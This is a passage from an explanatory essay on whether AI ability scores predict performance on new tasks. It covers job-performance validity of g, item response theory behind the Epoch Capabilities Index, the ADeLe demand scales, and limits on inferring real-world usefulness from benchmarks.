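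Similarity to the brain doesn't prove that a model is intelligent. AlKhamissi and colleagues found units in GPT-2 that respond selectively to language, as the brain's language network does, but GPT-2 performs at chance on the reasoning tasks in Han's study.

Han and colleagues argue, more ambitiously, that the similarity they found may reflect a general principle of intelligence, since brains and language models both developed separate systems for language and different kinds of reasoning, but by different routes. Similarly, bats and whales evolved echolocation separately, which suggests that it is a good solution to a common problem. Saving energy is one proposed reason for specialization in the brain, but it doesn't seem to apply to language models, because nothing in their training penalizes them for using more neurons.

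The comparison with bats and whales is too strong, because language models learn from text that people wrote. People write about feelings, falling objects and equations in different ways, and a model could learn those divisions from the text. Finding the same organization in a system trained without human language would be much stronger evidence that intelligence requires it.

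## Whether ability scores predict performance on new tasks

Experiments inside a model may explain why it scores well, but most people who use test scores want to predict its performance on new tasks. A hospital that wants a model to summarize patient records can't test it on every record, so it has to estimate from past results how the model will do on new ones. An ability score summarizes tests the model has already taken. It is useful here if it also improves the hospital's estimate, even if nobody knows what mechanism produced the score.

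### How well g predicts job performance

Psychologists have used ability scores to predict people's performance on new tasks for decades, mostly to help employers choose whom to hire. *General mental ability in the world of work* (2004) presents the older view, that general mental ability (another name for g) predicts performance within an occupation better than job experience or any other ability or trait. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published the best-known figure in 1998, a correlation of 0.51 between general mental ability and job performance.

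Recent estimates are much lower. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, by Paul Sackett and colleagues, combined 153 samples from this century, with a total of 40,740 workers. The average correlation was 0.16 before statistical corrections and 0.22 after them. A later, larger synthesis in the *Journal of Business and Psychology* covered over 109,000 workers in more than 200 recent samples. *Intelligence tests are a weaker predictor of job performance than long believed* (Dolan, 2026) reports that this synthesis found less than half the predictive power given in textbooks. If the textbook figure is 0.51, the new estimate is below about 0.26.

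If test scores and job performance both follow a normal distribution, a person in the top half on the test has a 67% chance of being in the top half at work when the correlation is 0.51, and a 57% chance when it is 0.22. With no correlation, the chance would be 50%.

Much of the dispute is about two corrections. One is a version of Spearman's correction for measurement error, applied only to the performance measure, usually a supervisor's rating. If two supervisors' ratings of the same workers correlate at 0.60, this correction raises the observed correlation of 0.16 to 0.16 / √0.60, or 0.21.

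The other correction is for range restriction, which also lowers correlations among AI models of similar ability. An employer who selects by test score hires few low scorers, so researchers never learn how the rest would have done. The usual correction is:

corrected correlation = r × u / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among the people hired, and u is the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among the people hired. If r is 0.20 and u is 1.5, the corrected correlation is 0.29.

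This correction suits predictive studies, in which researchers test applicants and measure their performance later. In a concurrent study, researchers test people who already have the job. The employer usually chose them in other ways, so their scores may vary almost as much as the applicants' did. According to SIOP's *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that earlier reviews had overcorrected for range restriction by applying corrections from predictive studies to concurrent ones. Their revised estimate from the older data was 0.31. They also found that structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions, may be the best predictor.

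Critics reply that making no correction for concurrent studies is also a mistake, and that estimates should account for each job's complexity. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) supports the continued use of the tests in hiring and admissions. But correcting for range restriction is unlikely to bring the estimate for recent samples back up to the old figure. To raise it from 0.21 to 0.51, applicants' scores would have to vary almost three times as much as those of the people hired. That would happen if employers hired only the top 3 or 4% of applicants on the test and considered nothing else.

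The low figure for people doesn't set a limit for AI, because supervisors' ratings are inconsistent, whereas researchers can grade everything a model produces and repeat the same task many times. Still, the figure is a warning that even a carefully built test with a century of research behind it may predict only a small part of job performance.

### One scale for models and tasks

Whether a test-taker succeeds depends on the difficulty of the task as well as on ability. Item response theory puts both on one scale:

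P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

P is the probability of success, and a is the slope, which sets how sharply the task separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. If the slope is 1.5, a test-taker with an ability of 1 has an 82% chance of success on a task of difficulty 0 and an 18% chance on a task of difficulty 2. If the slope is 0.5, those chances are 62% and 38%.

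Software estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the results. This allows comparisons between test-takers who took different sets of tests. If one model has results on benchmarks A and B, and another on B and C, their results on B put both models on the same scale. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged.

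The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI, applies this method to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Epoch AI's *Overview* says that it combines 41 of them. To fix the scale, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
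|---|---|---|
| Expected score at an index of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The formula accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. But the team had fitted the formula to these same scores, so the percentages measure how well one number summarizes scores already collected.

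A better test of prediction used results from outside the index. The evaluation organization METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long people take on the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from the index to the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of the models, then checked it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for 18 individual benchmarks. This supports combining benchmarks, although some of the agreement may come only from comparing old models with new ones.

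Other data give similar rankings. *Messier* (2026) fitted a simpler version, with the same slope for every task, to a separate collection of results on individual tasks. Its ranking of 74 models correlated at 0.84 with Epoch's. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) puts AI agents and computer science research tasks on one scale. Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first, followed by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Ranking the agents by the share of tasks they pass gives almost the same order. When every agent attempts the same tasks, item response theory is therefore mainly useful for placing the tasks on the same scale as the agents.

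*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that Epoch can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't tie its index to an outside quantity such as hours of work, but that this makes the index harder to interpret. A more serious limitation for prediction is that a new task has no difficulty value until several models have attempted it. The index can therefore help to estimate how another model will do on a known benchmark, but not how any model will do on an entirely new one.

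### Rating what each task demands

One way around this limitation is to judge a task's difficulty from its content. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote 18 scales for this purpose in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), and published the work in *Nature* in 2026. The team included Hernández-Orallo, who helped devise universal psychometrics, and Kyllonen.

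Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more, with a description and three examples at every level. Eleven scales cover cognitive demands, such as attention, logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other minds, and another five cover kinds of knowledge. The team left out working memory and processing speed, which it considered less informative about AI. A question about where someone will look for a marble that was moved while they were away may have a demand of 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

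The last two scales cover other reasons why a task can be hard. Atypicality is how unlikely the task is to have appeared on the internet or in books and tests, which helps account for practice. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need to complete the task. Ten simple additions are harder to get entirely right than one, but they don't require better reasoning. The researchers also record the chance that a random guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

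The language model GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. Five people also rated a sample of the questions and settled on a level for each. Agreement between their levels and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

To estimate one of a model's abilities, Zhou and colleagues use only questions where no other demand exceeds the demand for that ability. They calculate the model's success rate at each level of that demand and fit a curve to the results. The ability score is the level at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of the 3,785 qualifying natural science questions correctly and had an ability score of 4.3. Repeating the 699 hardest questions 500 times would have lowered its average below 40% but left its ability score at 4.3, because its success rate at each level would be the same.

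Repeating this for all 18 scales gives the model a profile that doesn't depend on which other models were tested. The ADeLe Team, named after Zhou and colleagues' set of rated questions, considers this a major advantage over Epoch AI's index. Epoch acknowledges that a model's index can shift slightly as other results come in, even if its own results haven't changed.

The demand scales have a weakness at the top, however. Few questions reach level 5, and the strongest models still answer many of those correctly. To complete the curve, Zhou and colleagues assume that success falls to zero at level 20 and give this artificial point half the total weight. Any ability score above 5 therefore depends partly on that assumption.

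Across the 15 models tested, knowledge mostly increased with model size. Models trained to reason at length did better at logical and quantitative reasoning. They also did better at understanding minds, although only about 300 questions tested this.

### How well the demands predict success

The profiles suggest that a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a task with matching demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. For the main test of prediction, however, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest for each model, which is a program that combines many decision trees. The forest predicted success from the 18 demands and how guessable the answer was, without using the ability scores.

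They compared it with two predictors that work from the wording of a question. One was a random forest that represents words as lists of numbers, called embeddings. The other was a small Llama model that they had trained further to predict success. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1:

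| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Embeddings | Further-trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

Predictions based on the demand ratings were no more accurate than the Llama predictor's on familiar tasks, but they lost less accuracy on new ones. They were also better calibrated. On new benchmarks, their predicted probabilities were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the Llama predictor. A model's average accuracy, the figure that companies usually publish, would score 0.5 at predicting which questions the model gets right, which is no better than chance, because it gives every question the same probability of success. These results are good evidence that the kind of demand a question makes,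 as well as its wording, affects whether a model can answer it.

The demand ratings have the smallest advantage over the Llama predictor for the models that most resemble current ones. For GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, the demand ratings scored 0.83 on new benchmarks and the Llama predictor 0.74. For OpenAI's o1, which does reason at length, the scores were 0.710 and 0.704. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results for strong models partly to a lack of very hard questions, which is plausible but would require harder questions to confirm.

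Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that its method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This figure appears to be the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, but AUROC isn't the share of correct predictions. On new tasks, the AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.85.

The results also don't establish that a model needs 18 separate ability scores. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the dimensions predicted about as well as the full set. The ADeLe Team says that one dimension predicts much less than many, but the main comparison didn't include a single rating of each question's overall difficulty, which is the obvious alternative.

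Later work has reused the scales more than it has tested them. *Scales++* (2025) used GPT-4o's ratings on 16 of the dimensions to choose smaller sets of test questions, which would make evaluations cheaper, but it didn't repeat the comparison on new tasks and benchmarks. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since it developed the first version, so the result needs independent replication on those systems.

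### From a benchmark to a real job

An ability score that predicts a model's answers on a new benchmark may not predict whether the model will do useful work. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) argues that when several steps connect the two, good evidence for each step separately doesn't guarantee the conclusion. For example, someone might argue that a model scores well on legal questions, so it must be good at legal reasoning, so a product built on it will write good research memos, and lawyers will catch the remaining mistakes.

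The argument starts from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far fits the rule that emeralds are green, but also the rule that emeralds are green if first examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The two rules differ only for emeralds that nobody has examined yet. Similarly, a high score on questions that come with all the relevant legal texts is consistent with general legal reasoning, but also with a narrower skill at using supplied texts. Only a task that requires the model to find the current law would distinguish the two. Reynolds uses Goodman's term "projectibility" for whether the evidence justifies a particular inference from observed cases to unobserved ones.

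Reynolds asks evaluators to record each study's system, cases, conditions, outcome and period. If one study's conclusion doesn't match the next study's starting point on all five, the argument linking them has a gap. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions about supplied texts correctly, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in a product's drafts. A fifth of the final memos could still omit a decisive case, because neither study measured omissions. In a similar real case, companies advertised legal research tools as free of made-up content because the tools draw on trusted databases, but a later study found such content in more than 17% of answers from two of the tools.

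A chain can also fail when the studies match. Reynolds considers systems whose mistakes differ in kind, so that reviewers catch some more easily than others. With invented numbers, the result could look like this:

| | Low benchmark score | High benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts per 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Usual defect | Invented citation | Missing case |
| Share that reviewers catch | 95% | 60% |
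| Defects left after review | 1 | 4 |

The system with the better benchmark score leads to worse finished work, which the average catch rate doesn't show. Reviewers catch 25 of 30 defects across both systems, or 83%. Applying that rate to each system would wrongly predict about three remaining defects from the low-scoring system and two from the high-scoring one.

A law firm can avoid the chain by testing the whole procedure on a sample of its own requests. Reynolds calls this replacement because the local test makes the benchmark unnecessary for that decision but doesn't confirm the benchmark's broader claim. Burnell and colleagues, who developed DeepMind's cognitive profiles, similarly write that cognitive tests are no substitute for evaluating a system on the work it will do. They recommend cognitive tests for explaining failures and improving models, and evaluations on real work for making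 deployment decisions and predicting economic effects.

A firm has to repeat local tests for each kind of work and whenever the system changes. Ability scores are attractive because one set might serve many purposes, so it is important to know whether a single number is enough.

### One overall score or a profile

Studies of people give mixed answers on whether specific abilities help predict performance alongside general intelligence (g). *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* found that narrow abilities improved predictions of performance at work and in training, especially the abilities that correlate least with g. PsyPost's *Specific cognitive skills rival general intelligence in predicting socioeconomic success* describes a study that separated g from practical technical knowledge, mental speed, and the balance between mathematical and verbal skill. Together, these three rivalled g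 as predictors of education, income and occupation. But in the study of college grades covered by PsyPost's *General intelligence and a strong work ethic are the best predictors*, mathematical knowledge and almost all the other specific tests added nothing to the predictions from general intelligence.

These findings are compatible. Grades average performance over many courses, so a general score suits them, but a particular job may depend on a skill that the general score hardly reflects. A profile should therefore help most when a task relies heavily on one ability and test-takers have different strengths.

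It also has to measure those differences reliably. If two tests are equally reliable, the reliability of the difference between their scores is:

(reliability of each test − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them)

If two tests each have a reliability of 0.90 and correlate at 0.40, the difference between their scores has a reliability of 0.83. If they correlate at 0.80, that reliability drops to 0.50, and half of the apparent variation in strengths is noise. Common AI benchmarks often correlate at 0.7 or more, so they must be very reliable to support a profile of strengths.

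Models do have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its index predicted on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Epoch AI warns that highly specialized models can get a low general index, and it now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

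*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single number with separate scores for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. Separate scores can be more informative than a total, but also less stable. The paper estimates that models have passed every human group on scientific knowledge but still trail human experts on fluid intelligence. However, four of its ten statistical runs settled on a different solution, which moves the forecast dates for overtaking people by months or years.

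The published results can't show which predicts better, because Epoch's index estimates which model will do best on average, while the demand scales estimate which questions a given model will get wrong. A fair comparison would need results for many models on real work, with all predictions fixed in advance. One method would combine a single ability score with a single difficulty rating for each task, and the other would combine an ability profile with ratings of each task on several demands. Both methods need task ratings, because otherwise the profile could predict better merely by including more information about the tasks.

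The tasks should require different abilities, and the models should have different strengths. Otherwise, the two methods will make nearly the same predictions. Some models should be newer than any used to develop the scores, and some tasks should be of an unfamiliar kind. Researchers should also compare both methods with a small trial, such as testing each model on 50 examples of the job itself. If the trial predicts later performance better than either method, ability scores would be useful mainly for choosing which models to try.
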